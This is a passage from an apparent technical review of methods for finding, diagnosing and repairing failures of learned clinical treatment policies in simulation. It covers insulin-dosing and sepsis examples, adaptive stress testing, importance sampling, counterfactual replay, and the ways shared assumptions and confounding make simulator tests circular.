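The toy patient involves only one decision, so its likeliest failure can be worked out by hand. Suppose insulin sensitivity $s$ follows a normal distribution with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, and sensor error $e$ follows an independent one with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 15. From a glucose of 180, the policy gives $(60+e)/40$ units. Glucose falls below 54 if this dose lowers it by more than 126, which happens when

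$$s\,(60+e)>5040$$

The likelihood of any combination depends on its squared distance from the average patient with an accurate sensor, measured in standard deviations:

$$D^2=\left(\frac{s-40}{10}\right)^2+\left(\frac{e}{15}\right)^2$$

A smaller $D^2$ means a more likely combination, because the probability density is proportional to $e^{-D^2/2}$ (here $e$ is the mathematical constant 2.718).

| Failure | Sensitivity | Sensor error | $D^2$ |
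|---|---|---|---|
| High sensitivity alone | 84 | 0 | 19.4 |
| Sensor error alone | 40 | +66 | 19.4 |
| The extreme case from the previous section | 60 | +30 | 8.0 |
| Likeliest failure | 58 | +27 | 6.5 |

Sensitivity or error alone would have to be 4.4 standard deviations from its average to cause a failure, but 1.8 each is enough if both are high. This combined failure is the most likely one, about 630 times as likely as either single-factor failure. A search for the lowest score would miss it, because the score keeps falling as sensitivity and error increase further.

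The most likely failure depends on the assumed distributions. With a more accurate sensor, whose errors have a standard deviation of 5, it moves to a sensitivity of about 73 and an error of about +9, and its $D^2$ rises to 14.2. If the tester's figure for sensor error is wrong, the search will identify the wrong patients.

### Tree search and deep learning

Real courses have many decisions, so the second agent has to learn which sequences of disturbances work. Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search. The program builds a tree in which each branch is a choice of disturbance. At a point $s$ in the tree, it usually follows the existing branch $x$ with the highest value of

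$$Q(s,x)+c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,x)}}$$

$Q$ is the average total reward from courses that took this branch, and the second term is a bonus for branches that the program has rarely tried. $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the point, $N(s,x)$ is the number of times the program has used the branch, and $c$ sets the size of the bonus. Occasionally the program adds a new branch. When it reaches a point it has not visited before, it completes the course with random disturbances and uses the total reward to update the averages along the path.

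In this version, each branch is a seed, a number that determines the simulator's next random draws. Running the same seeds again reproduces the same course, so the tester does not need access to the simulator's internal state. This would suit a medical device whose software testers can run but not inspect.

Lee and colleagues searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and found near-collisions in 18 of them. In a comparison with equal computing time, ordinary random simulation found none.

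*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) replaced tree search with a neural network that observes the state of the simulation and chooses the disturbances. The paper measured likelihood as in the toy example, by the distance from the average disturbance. In three scenarios with pedestrians at a crossing, the network found collisions that were more likely than those found by tree search.

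They also report that the network needed less than 1% as many simulator steps as tree search, but this overstates its advantage. In one scenario, it needed 43% as many by their own figures. They calculated these percentages after multiplying the average number of steps in a tree search by 100, to represent the number of searches needed for confidence in the result. A single search took an average of about 4.9 million, 18,500 and 16.1 million steps in the three scenarios, compared with 800,000, 800,000 and 1 million for the network. A single tree search can therefore take fewer steps than the network when failures are easy to find.

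### Failures in one system but not another

Developers often want to know whether a new policy fails where an existing one would not. Lee and colleagues' differential version of the search runs two simulators in parallel from the same seeds, one with the new system and one with the old. The second agent, which searches for failures, earns the bonus if the new system fails and loses the same amount if the old one does. It also earns more when the new system comes close to failure and the old one stays far from it.

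Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 aircraft encounters for cases in which ACAS X failed but the older system, TCAS, did not. They kept the ten best courses from each encounter, and 28 of these 27,000 courses, from 10 encounters, were such failures. When they searched for cases in which TCAS failed but ACAS X did not, they found 39, from 22 encounters.

For an insulin policy, the existing system could be an earlier version of the software or a fixed infusion rate. Testers would then search for simulated patients who develop low glucose only under the new policy. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues similarly compared simulations of the same night with the controller on and off.

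### From a search to a failure rate

A search targets difficult cases, so the number of failures it finds is not a failure rate. Lee and colleagues found 18 near-collisions in 100 encounters, but they started from positions likely to lead to one and then looked for the worst disturbances. In random simulations of nearly 6 million encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision probability of about 0.00017.

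Importance sampling can turn a search into an estimate of the rate. The tester draws patients and disturbances from a distribution $q$ that produces many failures, and then gives each failure a weight to correct for this:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p_0(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf 1\{x_i\text{ fails}\}$$

Here $p_0$ is the realistic distribution, and the last term is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The weights work as they do in off-policy evaluation, except that the tester chooses $q$ and can tailor it to the problem.

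For the toy patient, the tester could keep both standard deviations but centre the draws on the most likely failure, at a sensitivity of 58 and an error of +27. About 48% of the draws would then fail. The failing draws have an average weight of about 0.01, so the estimated failure rate is 0.48%, the correct rate for the realistic distribution. Reaching a standard error of 10% of that rate takes about 300 runs with this method and about 21,000 with ordinary random draws.

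*In-silico Risk Analysis of Personalized Artificial Pancreas Controllers via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) used importance sampling to estimate the risk of low glucose overnight. It tested one child, one adolescent and one adult from the UVA/Padova simulator. For each patient, it slightly varied 61 physiological parameters, along with the carbohydrate in the evening meal and the length of the overnight fast. The meal and fasting data came from a US nutrition survey.

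They used the cross-entropy method to find a good $q$. The program draws 1,000 cases, finds roughly the 1% with the lowest glucose and shifts the distribution toward them. It then draws 1,000 more from the new distribution and repeats the process, so each round samples more dangerous cases.

With 100,000 runs per patient, this method found 2 to 10 times as many episodes of low glucose as random sampling. It also reduced the variance of the estimates by a factor of 2 to 4, so it would need only a quarter to a half as many runs for the same precision. The gain was largest for the child, whose episodes were the rarest.

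However, the program concentrated on one type of failure, in which the patient ate too much. Overlooking other types is a serious risk with importance sampling. If a policy also fails when a patient fasts for a long time, and $q$ almost never generates long fasts, most estimates will miss those failures and be too low. They may also look precise, because the sample lacks the rare draws that would reveal the problem. Testers can reduce this risk by taking some draws from the realistic distribution.

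### Unavoidable and repeated failures

A search can also return failures that are of little use to developers. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) ran adaptive stress testing on a simulated road with two cars and two pedestrians. The search returned 25 failures, and in all of them a pedestrian came too close to a car that had already stopped. The car could not have avoided any of these failures, and because they were all versions of the same event, developers could learn little more from the 25 than from one.

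Corso and colleagues tried two changes to the reward. To avoid repeats, they gave the second agent more reward for failures that followed different paths from the ones it had already found. The new search also returned 25 failures. In 4 of them a car did not brake enough for a pedestrian, in 6 one car got too close to the other, and in 15 the pedestrian was still to blame.

To exclude unavoidable failures, Corso and colleagues counted a collision only if the car had already broken a published set of driving rules. In a test with one pedestrian, the car had behaved improperly in every collision found with this requirement, but was not at fault in most of those found without it. They did not test the two changes together.

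An insulin policy can have unavoidable failures too. A pump can lower glucose but cannot raise it, so if a patient starts at 50 mg/dL, no policy can keep glucose above 54. The tester can check for this by rerunning the same course with no insulin. If glucose still falls below 54, the policy did not cause the failure. Failures in sepsis are harder to check, because a patient may die under any treatment and there is no equally simple test of whether a better policy would have prevented the death.

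### Recent work on learned agents

Most recent research on testing learned policies comes from software engineering and uses games, robots and driving. A common method is fuzzing, in which a program makes many small changes to test cases and builds on those that look promising. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five fuzzing methods with random testing on a simple driving game, a walking robot and a realistic driving simulator. Random testing was competitive on simple tasks, while guided methods were more useful on complex ones. MDPFuzz found the most failures, but they were less varied than those found by a method designed for variety.

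The policies that Kang and colleagues tested failed in 1.1% to 7.2% of random cases. At those rates, 1,000 random runs would usually include at least ten failures, so the results are weak evidence about a policy that fails once in 10,000 patients.

Kang and colleagues counted a failure only if a second, independently trained policy succeeded in the same case. This excludes unavoidable failures without requiring a set of rules, but it also discards avoidable failures that both policies share. A clinical tester could use a treatment protocol as the second policy.

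Other tools save time by predicting which cases will fail before running them. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) points out that two established tools, STARLA and Indago, depend on test cases from training that are labelled as passes or failures. Those labels may be out of date, because the policy keeps changing during training. A search that starts from known failures may also only find them again. *DreamTest* (2026) addresses both problems by rerunning each case with the final policy and counting only new failures. Clinical developers could do the same whenever they retrain a policy.

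*Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of a safety test to train a second policy, called a challenger, by offline reinforcement learning. The method then searches for starting states from which the challenger earns a higher reward than the original policy. In five non-clinical control tasks, it found an average of 2,518 such cases per task. These cases show where the original policy could do better, but a higher reward does not necessarily mean safer treatment.

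### Use on clinical policies

Researchers have made very little use of these search methods on learned clinical policies. The controller in the 2016 study followed hand-written rules, and O'Kelly and colleagues described their work on artificial pancreas controllers as preliminary. Other tests of insulin software have used planned cases instead of a search. *Design and Validation of an Open-Source Closed-Loop Testbed for Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2022) reports 882 simulations that combined 14 faults with nine combinations of start time and duration and seven starting glucose levels. In one of them, false sensor readings led the controller to raise the insulin dose, and glucose fell below 50 mg/dL. The test could find only failures that occurred at the planned settings.

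*A Principled Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (2026) compares two versions of the same insulin software, a task well suited to the differential search, but it does not simulate catastrophic failures of the algorithm. Part of the study replays patients' data and assumes that insulin has a linear effect, which makes those results unreliable if the two versions give very different doses.

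The prostate cancer study by Xie and colleagues came closer to adaptive stress testing of a learned clinical policy, because a second program learned to pick the harmful settings. The program picked them only for the harm they caused, so the study's results show how badly a policy can do under the permitted changes, but not which failures are most likely in practice.

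## Finding the cause of a failure and repairing the policy

A simulated course of treatment can fail for several reasons. The policy may have chosen badly, the reward may have favoured the harmful dose, the training data may have been misleading, or the simulated patient may have responded as no real patient would. Before repairing anything, testers should reproduce the failure and find the smallest change that still causes it. They should then check whether the same course could occur in a real patient and whether any treatment would have prevented the harm.

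### Reproducing and reducing the failure

The tester first reruns the course with the same patient, disturbances and random numbers. If the result differs, something in the test is varying outside the tester's control, and they need to find it before going further.

Many of the changes in a failing case may be irrelevant to the harm. The 2016 artificial-pancreas search could alter about 120 sensor readings in one night. Delta debugging, which Zeller and Hildebrandt introduced for testing software, removes the irrelevant changes automatically. Suppose a failing night differs from an uneventful one because it has a large dinner, a late dose and six sensor errors. The algorithm in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* simulates the night with four of these eight changes, then with the other four. If either half still causes the failure, the algorithm discards the other half and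 repeats the process. Otherwise it divides the changes into smaller groups, and tests each group alone and all the changes without that group. It stops when removing any one of the remaining changes makes the failure disappear.

The toy patient's failure occurs only with both changes, a sensitivity of 60 and a sensor error of +30 mg/dL, so the tester can make them smaller but can't remove either. At a sensitivity of 60, any error above +24 mg/dL causes glucose to fall from 180 to below 54.

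*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) notes that the classical method assumes a test gives the same result every time. Many simulated patients also change at random, so a reduced case might pass by luck. Tying each random number to a specific event, as in a comparison of two policies, prevents most of these lucky passes. The tester can also run each reduced case many times and compare failure rates.

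### Could it happen, and could anyone have prevented it?

A clinician should then read the reduced course and look for measurements that do not occur together, or drug responses that are too fast or too slow. If the course is impossible, the tester should write a rule that excludes it and apply the rule to every course, including those the policy passed. Discarding implausible courses only when the policy fails them would make the policy look safer than it is.

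Sepsis has no check as simple as rerunning an insulin course without insulin, but Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, offer a useful definition. A dead end is a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. To find dead ends, they define a value $Q_D^*(s,a)$ for which

$$-Q_D^*(s,a)=\text{the lowest achievable probability of death after action } a \text{ in state } s$$

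For each action, a tester can calculate the patient's risk of death, assuming the best possible treatment from the next decision onward. If the risk is 100% for every action, the patient has already reached a dead end and the cause lies earlier. If it is 12% for the best action and 65% for the policy's choice, that choice added 53 percentage points to the risk. In a simulator with known probabilities, such as ICU-Sepsis, the tester can calculate these figures exactly by working backwards from the final states.

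Fatemi and colleagues had only patient records, so they trained one neural network to estimate this risk and another to estimate the best chance of recovery. They treated a state as a dead end only if both networks identified it as one. They report that 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill sepsis patients reduced the chance of survival, in some cases 24 hours before death. This figure is an estimate from records in which the sickest patients also receive the most treatment, so it is not a count of clinical errors. *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applied a later version to 6,188 sepsis patients, of whom 836 died.

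### Assigning the failure

If the course is plausible and avoidable, the tester can compare it with a safer course from the same starting point.

| Source of the failure | Typical sign | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The safer course earns more reward, but the policy does not choose it | Train further, with more cases like this one |
| Reward | The harmful course earns more reward than the safer one | Change the reward or add a limit |
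| Data | Few records support the harmful action, or the policy lacks a measurement it needs | Exclude the action, collect more data or add the measurement |
| Simulator | The patient's response contradicts known physiology | Correct the simulator and repeat the test |

A failure can have more than one cause. For example, the sudden dose changes that Choudhary and colleagues warn about can come from both the reward and a state that omits the previous dose. A reward penalty for sudden changes is then not enough, because the policy chooses each dose without information about the previous one.

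### Trajectory inspection

In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) developed a way to find such faults with clinicians' help. They rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code, using 20,090 intensive-care admissions. This version includes a table of transition probabilities between 750 patient states, so it can simulate how a patient would fare under the policy.

Ji and colleagues selected cases in two ways. They looked for states in which the policy recommended a treatment that was much more aggressive than what clinicians usually gave and that clinicians had chosen at most 1% of the time. They also looked for patients whose simulated outcomes were much better than their actual ones. For each selected patient, they simulated five continuations under the policy and read them alongside the actual vital signs, treatments and clinical notes.

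The first patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Doctors had largely stopped her fluids and vasopressors and were giving her drugs to remove excess fluid. Twenty hours into her stay, the policy restarted both treatments at higher doses, which would probably have increased her risk of fluid in the lungs. In two of the five continuations, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving vasopressors, although doctors would normally have weaned her off these drugs and monitored her first. Her simulated blood pressure barely changed at the next step, although vasopressors usually act within half an hour.

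The second patient had advanced lung cancer and pneumonia. He died after he, his family and his doctors chose comfort care. All five continuations predicted that he would survive for at least 90 days on limited fluids and vasopressors, which could not have treated the cancer. The patient state did not include the tumour, and the reward counted only survival, even though the goal of his care had changed to comfort.

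Two patients cannot show how common a fault is, so Ji and colleagues checked what they had noticed against the whole dataset. They found three problems:

- **Early discharge.** The original study cut each record off after 20 four-hour blocks and then added the patient's 90-day outcome as the next state. Many patients were still in intensive care at that point, but the data made it look as if their stay had ended. The table therefore overestimated the chance of leaving at earlier steps. Simulated stays were too short even under the clinicians' own treatment.
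- **High doses based on few patients.** In the first patient's state, clinicians had given the policy's preferred treatment 6 times in the training data, and all 6 patients survived. Of 161 patients who received the most common treatment, 148 survived. At that 92% survival rate, six patients in a row would survive about 60% of the time, so the policy's preference may rest on luck, as with rare actions in ICU-Sepsis. In the 100 states where the policy's choice was rarest, it had an average of 6.4 records behind it, compared with 154.5 for the most common treatment. The usual treatment in 99 of those states included no vasopressor, but the policy recommended one in 87.
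- **Discharge on vasopressors.** Among survivors who left intensive care, 4.9% of the training records ended with the patient on vasopressors, compared with 52.8% of the simulated courses. The four-hour blocks recorded only the highest dose, so a patient who came off the drug early in a block still appeared to be on it at discharge.

More training would not have fixed any of these faults, because they came from how the original study prepared the data. Ji and colleagues did not correct them and retrain the policy, so their work shows that inspection can find problems but not how much safer repairs would make the policy. Their method deliberately focuses on extreme cases and could miss a harmful recommendation that is only slightly unusual.

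### Replaying a recorded course

The continuations in trajectory inspection use new random draws, so a simulated patient may do better than the real one through luck alone. A counterfactual replay instead asks what would have happened to the same patient, with the same luck, under different treatment. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, proposed a way to do this when the next state is random. They assume that the patient's next state is

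$$S'=\arg\max_j\,(\log p_j+g_j),\qquad g_j=-\log(-\log u_j)$$

Here $p_j$ is the probability of state $j$ under the treatment given, and $u_j$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Each possible state gets a score, and the patient moves to the state with the highest one. The $g_j$ are called Gumbel variables and represent the patient's luck. To replay a step, the program draws values of $g_j$ that would have led to the recorded outcome, keeps them, replaces each $p_j$ with the probability of state $j$ under the new treatment, and finds the highest score again.

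Oberst and Sontag tested this on their sepsis simulator. They generated 1,000 courses under a near-optimal policy with access to every variable, then removed glucose and diabetes from the records. They estimated a table of transition probabilities from the remaining data and trained a new policy on that table. The new policy scored higher than the original under both weighted importance sampling and simulation with the learned table, but performed worse than the original in the actual simulator.

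The replay gave a similarly optimistic average because it used the same table, but it also linked each prediction to a particular patient. In about 10% of the recorded courses, the patient died but the replay predicted discharge under the new policy. In one of these, the policy stopped all treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The simulator discharges a patient only when all four vital signs are normal and treatment has stopped. The table omitted glucose, so stopping treatment once the other three were normal seemed to lead to discharge. A doctor reading the patient's chart could have noticed the low glucose.

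### Would this patient have survived?

Suppose a patient died under a treatment with 40% mortality, and an alternative has 10% mortality. The replay uses Gumbel values consistent with the death, such as 1.0 for death and 0.2 for survival. With these values, death scores log 0.4 + 1.0 = 0.08 and survival scores log 0.6 + 0.2 = −0.31, so the patient dies. Under the alternative, death scores −1.30 and survival scores 0.09, so the patient survives. If the value for death had been 3.0, the patient would have died under both treatments. Across all values consistent with the original death, the patient dies under the alternative 25% of the time.

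This answer does not follow from the two mortality rates alone. The table shows two ways 100 similar patients could respond. In both, 40 die under the original treatment and 10 die under the alternative.

| | Die under both | Saved by the alternative | Killed by the alternative | Survive under both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 10 | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| Opposite extreme | 0 | 40 | 10 | 50 |

Under Gumbel-max, 10 of the 40 patients who died (25%) would also have died under the alternative treatment. But any share from 0 to 25% fits the same mortality rates. The share would be zero if, for example, the alternative were a drug that kills only patients with a certain allergy, all of whom would have survived the original treatment. Even a perfect randomised trial could not determine the share, because each patient's outcome is known under only one of the treatments.

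When the only possible outcomes are survival and death, Gumbel-max assumes that a treatment with lower mortality never kills a patient who would have survived on the other treatment. A tester using it to look for patients harmed by switching to the lower-mortality treatment would find none, even if the switch harmed 10 in every 100.

Rerunning a simulator with the same random numbers does not avoid the problem. If the program draws one number and the patient dies when that number is below the mortality rate, the answer is again 25%. If it draws a separate number for each treatment, the answer is 10%. Both programs produce the correct mortality rates, so the difference comes only from how someone wrote the code.

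*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) calculates a range of answers instead of choosing one mechanism. Without further assumptions, the range for this patient is 0 to 25%. Ranges this wide quickly become uninformative over many steps, so the paper adds two assumptions. One is that a patient who had an outcome under one treatment would be at least as likely as patients in general to have it under another, which narrows the range here to 10 to 25%. Records cannot confirm these assumptions either, but users can remove any that a clinician considers wrong.

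They also used the ranges to choose treatments with the best worst-case result. On 100 simulated sepsis courses, these choices had an average worst-case value of 1,660, compared with −85 for choices based on Gumbel-max. In a separate test on one sepsis course that had ended very badly, the Gumbel-max choices did better on average, though neither method reliably improved the outcome.

*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) extends the method to find the fewest actions that would have had to change to reach a chosen expected result. It also accounts for uncertainty in probabilities estimated from limited data. After a failed course of treatment, a tester could use the extended method to identify one or two critical doses. In non-clinical tests, Gumbel-max often underestimated how many changes were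 needed, so a developer relying on it might correct one dose when two needed correcting. The new method does not yet account for unmeasured confounding.

### Repairing the policy

When the harmful course of treatment earned more reward than the safe one, the usual repair is to change the reward, as in the AI Clinician's retraining. But the policy will still choose a penalized action if the expected gain is larger than the penalty. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) combines a penalty for vasopressor use with a separate safety limit of 8.5 mmol/L on lactate. Its reward is based on an organ failure score that uses vasopressor use as a proxy for the state of the circulation, so the drug counts against the policy twice. A policy trained this way needs tests for untreated low blood pressure as well as for high doses.

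Developers can instead limit the policy's actions. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (2020) pairs a learned policy with a safety controller that replaces unsafe actions, then retrains the policy on those corrections so that the controller rarely has to intervene. If the repair only partly succeeds, the controller has to stay in place.

A limit can also fix the known failure but leave failures in similar patients. Suppose the developer caps the toy policy's dose at 2 units. The patient who started at 180 mg/dL, with a sensitivity of 60 and a sensor error of +30, now ends at 60 instead of 45 and passes. But if the same patient starts at 170, the sensor shows 200 and the policy gives exactly 2 units, which the cap allows, and glucose falls to 50. With this sensitivity and sensor error, the policy still fails for any starting glucose between 162 and 174.

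A cap of 1.8 units removes all of these failures, but it also undertreats some patients. A patient who starts at 260 with a sensitivity of 40 and an accurate sensor would end at 188 instead of 120. The cap also doesn't correct the original mistake, since the policy still doses everyone as if their sensitivity were 40.

The third option is to add the failing cases to the training data. In the prostate cancer study, training with measurement errors reduced the harm those errors caused. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) describes a loop that searches for failures, changes the policy to remove them and searches again, keeping all earlier failures in the set used for repair. A verifier is a program that, unlike an ordinary search, can prove that no failures remain. If the loop uses one, the policy is safe when the loop ends, at least within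 the model that the verifier checked. However, the loop may never end, because each repair can create new failures.

### Testing the repaired policy

The developer should first rerun every known failure to confirm that the repair worked. Passing these cases is weak evidence of overall safety, because the developer changed the policy specifically to pass them. The developer should also test the repaired policy on new simulated patients and disturbances and search again for failures, since the conditions under which it performs worst have probably changed. Running the old and new versions on the same new patients will show whether the repair harmed any who were previously safe.

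Once developers use new cases to choose between repairs, those cases no longer give a fair test of the chosen version. Suppose ten repaired versions each fail in 1% of patients. Each version has a 37% chance of getting through 100 random runs without a failure. If their results are independent, there is a 99% chance that at least one version will do so. A developer who picks that version will have a perfect result for a policy no safer than the other nine. Developers should therefore keep a final set of cases that nobody uses during repair, and run only the chosen version on it. If that version fails and they change it again, they need another unused set.

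## When the simulator shares the policy's assumptions

Holding out a final set of simulated patients stops a developer from choosing a repair that passed by luck. It does not protect against errors in the simulator, because the new patients follow the same equations or probabilities as the old ones. If the policy and the simulator share a false assumption, the testing is circular, and the policy can pass every test and still harm real patients.

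### How a test becomes circular

A simulator shares a policy's assumptions most directly when the policy is trained and tested in it. Training favors whatever earns the most reward in the simulator, including reward that exists only because of the simulator's mistakes. In MedGym's sepsis equations, for example, more fluid always raises blood oxygen. A policy trained on them could learn to give too much fluid, and a test on the same equations would score this as good care. *Medical world models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of simulators learned from patient data, points out that small errors also compound from one step to the next, so long simulated courses can become unreliable.

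A policy can even exploit errors that are due to chance. Suppose 25 doses all give patients an 80% chance of survival, and a developer estimates survival for each dose from the records of 20 patients who received it. The estimates will scatter around 80%, and the highest will average about 95%. A policy trained in a simulator built from these estimates will choose the dose with the highest one, and a test in the same simulator will show about 95% survival, however many patients the tester simulates. In a simulator fitted to different patients, survival at that dose would average 80%. Developers can therefore catch this error by splitting their records before they start, then training the policy on one part and fitting the test simulator to the other.

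Splitting the records does not help if they are all misleading in the same way. In Oberst and Sontag's experiment, every record left out the patient's glucose level and diabetes status, so more records would not have exposed the new policy's mistake.

Designers can also leave a harm out of the simulator. A team that overlooks exercise when choosing an insulin policy's inputs will probably overlook it again when choosing the simulator's equations. Tests in that simulator then cannot show that the policy needs to respond to exercise but has no way to do so.

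Finally, the range of test conditions may reflect the designers' beliefs. If they believe that a glucose sensor is never wrong by more than 20 mg/dL, they will probably test errors only up to 20. The policy then passes on the toy patient who starts at 180 mg/dL, even with a sensitivity of 60, and the designers don't see that it fails at an error of +30.

The estimated failure rate also depends on how the simulator assumes factors vary together. The toy patient's rate was 0.48% with insulin sensitivity and sensor error independent. If they had a correlation of 0.5, so that more sensitive patients also tended to have sensors that read too high, the rate would be about 1.8%. Zhao recommends basing test ranges on observed or clinically plausible changes, and warns that a worst case gives "false comfort" if it excludes the change that actually occurs.

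### A drug that looks harmful in the records

Unmeasured confounding occurs when a factor missing from the records influences both the treatment and the outcome. The following invented example shows how it can invalidate a whole programme of tests.

Half of the patients with a disease are severely ill. A drug lowers mortality from 50% to 40% in severe cases and from 10% to 5% in mild ones. Clinicians can tell who is severely ill, and they give the drug to 90% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones, but they do not record severity. In 2,000 patients, the results would be as follows.

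| | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 900 | 360 | 100 | 50 |
| Mild | 100 | 5 | 900 | 90 |
| All, as recorded | 1,000 | 365 (36.5%) | 1,000 | 140 (14%) |

The records contain only the last row. A simulator fitted to them gives a mortality of 36.5% with the drug and 14% without it. The true figures, if everyone or no one received the drug, come from weighting severe and mild patients equally:

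$$\text{treated: } 0.5(0.40)+0.5(0.05)=22.5\%,\qquad \text{untreated: } 0.5(0.50)+0.5(0.10)=30\%$$

The drug helps both groups, but it appears to more than double mortality because most of the patients who received it were severely ill.

A policy trained on these records will learn to withhold the drug from everyone. In the simulator, mortality is 14% under this policy and 25.25% under clinicians, so the policy easily meets a requirement that mortality be no higher than under current care. A search for patients who would do better with the drug finds none, because the simulator gives every patient the same two risks. Changing the random numbers or drawing new patients does not change these results.

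Off-policy evaluation by importance weighting also gives 14%, counting each untreated patient twice because clinicians treated half of the patients. Its agreement with the simulator doesn't make the estimate more credible, because both methods assume that the records contain every factor that affected both treatment and survival. Zhao makes the same point about off-policy estimates, which can agree with one another while sharing a false assumption.

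The simulator also reproduces the recorded overall mortality. If a random half of simulated patients get the drug, the same proportion that clinicians treated, 25.25% die, exactly as in the records. The simulator predicts that withholding the drug would lead to about 113 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients than under clinicians. In real patients, withholding it would raise mortality to 30%, which is about 48 more deaths per 1,000.

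More data would make the estimate more precise without correcting its bias. With 1,000 untreated patients, the estimate of 14% has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. Increasing the sample to a million would reduce the standard error to about 0.03 points, but the estimate would still be 16 points too low.

If clinicians recorded severity, developers could fit the simulator separately to severe and mild patients, and it would show that the drug helps both. But developers may not know which factor is missing, and clinicians may base decisions on things that are hard to record, such as how ill a patient looks.

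### Evidence from synthetic patients

Synthea is an open-source program that generates synthetic health records from published statistics and hand-written disease modules. The modules largely follow clinical guidelines. *The validity of synthetic clinical data* (Chen, Chun and colleagues, 2019) compared about 1.2 million of Synthea's synthetic Massachusetts residents with real patients on four measures of healthcare quality.

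| Measure | Synthea | Massachusetts |
|---|---|---|
| Up to date with colorectal cancer screening | 63% or 68.7% | 77.3% |
| Died within 30 days of admission for worsening COPD, a lung disease | 0.7% (3 of 409) | 7.0% |
| Complications after hip or knee replacement | 0% (0 of 207) | 2.9% |
| High blood pressure brought under control | 0% (0 of 241,311) | 74.5% |

The paper gives two figures for screening, and both are much closer to the real rate than the results for blood pressure control or COPD deaths are to theirs. Synthea reproduced which services people received more accurately than what happened to them afterwards. With a broader definition of a COPD admission, 30-day mortality rose to 4.7% or 5.7%, depending on which of the paper's two figures is right.

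The lack of surgical complications is unlikely to be due to chance. At the real rate, 207 operations would lead to about six complications, with a 0.2% chance of none. Chen and colleagues found that the synthetic records used a code for only one of the eight complications in the measure. They concluded that Synthea did not model departures from recommended care or their consequences.

These gaps could make a policy look safer or less effective than it is. A policy that recommended too many joint replacements would cause no complications in these patients, and one that treated high blood pressure well would appear to have no benefit. The study covered only four measures and tested a version of Synthea with 38 disease modules, so its figures may not apply to later versions. Any generator based on guidelines could still have the same weakness, because guidelines describe how care should go.

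### Evidence from simulated benchmarks

Simulated data can also favour one method over another. Researchers often test methods that predict how much each person will benefit from a treatment on a benchmark called IHDP. It uses the real characteristics of 747 premature infants with low birth weight, but computes their outcomes from formulas, so that each infant's outcome is known both with and without the treatment, a programme of specialist childcare:

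$$\mu_0(x)=e^{(x+A)\beta},\qquad \mu_1(x)=x\beta-\omega$$

Here $x$ is the infant's characteristics, $\mu_0$ is the expected outcome without treatment and $\mu_1$ is the expected outcome with it. The weights $\beta$ appear in both formulas and change between versions of the benchmark. $A$ and $\omega$ are offsets. In an influential comparison on this benchmark, a neural network called TARNet had an average error of 0.88, while the causal forest method had one of 3.8.

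In *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*, Curth and van der Schaar (2021) asked why TARNet does better than causal forest on this benchmark. TARNet first learns features that help predict the outcomes both with and without treatment, then predicts each outcome from them. This closely matches the benchmark, where both outcomes depend on the same weighted sum, $x\beta$. Causal forest estimates the treatment's effect directly, which is hard here because the effect is the difference between a straight line and an exponential curve.

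They then changed only the formula for the treated outcome, adding $\mu_0$ to it, which made the treatment effect linear, $x\beta-\omega$. This reversed almost all of their conclusions about which methods were better, and causal forest did best throughout. The original result therefore depended heavily on how well each method suited the formulas.

How researchers averaged the results also mattered. The spread of treatment effects across the benchmark's 100 versions ranges from 0.04 to 51.51, so a few versions with very large errors dominate the average. In *Really Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*, a fuller paper from the same year, Curth, Svensson and colleagues note that these versions also seem the least realistic. In them, the treatment greatly harms some infants, although the original trial found that it improved cognitive test scores.

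A larger comparison, *Real vs. Semi-Simulated* (Panagopoulos, 2026), found that the rankings of methods on simulated data did not carry over to real data, even with the same measure of performance. It tested 19 combinations of methods and models on 112 simulated datasets and five real ones. The order of the methods changed somewhat even in a pair of datasets where the simulated version kept the real people and their treatments and replaced only the outcomes.

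This does not prove the rankings from real data were right. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without treatment, so measures based on real data are indirect. These benchmarks also involve only one treatment decision. Errors in a simulated patient could matter more for a policy that makes many decisions, because each decision changes the patient's state before the next.

### Evidence from treatment records

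Developers who fit a simulator to hospital records need to know whether the records explain clinicians' choices. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (Spear, Pope and Sebire, 2026) applies a standard check to sepsis data of the kind used to train the AI Clinician.

The check uses a model of how likely each patient was to receive each treatment. It gives more weight to patients who received a treatment that was unlikely for them. If the model is right, patients who received different treatments should have similar measurements on average after weighting. For a single choice between treatment ($A=1$) and no treatment ($A=0$), this means

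$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathbf 1\{A=1\}\,S}{e(S)}-\frac{\mathbf 1\{A=0\}\,S}{1-e(S)}\right]=0$$

where $S$ is a recorded measurement and $e(S)$ is the estimated probability of treatment.

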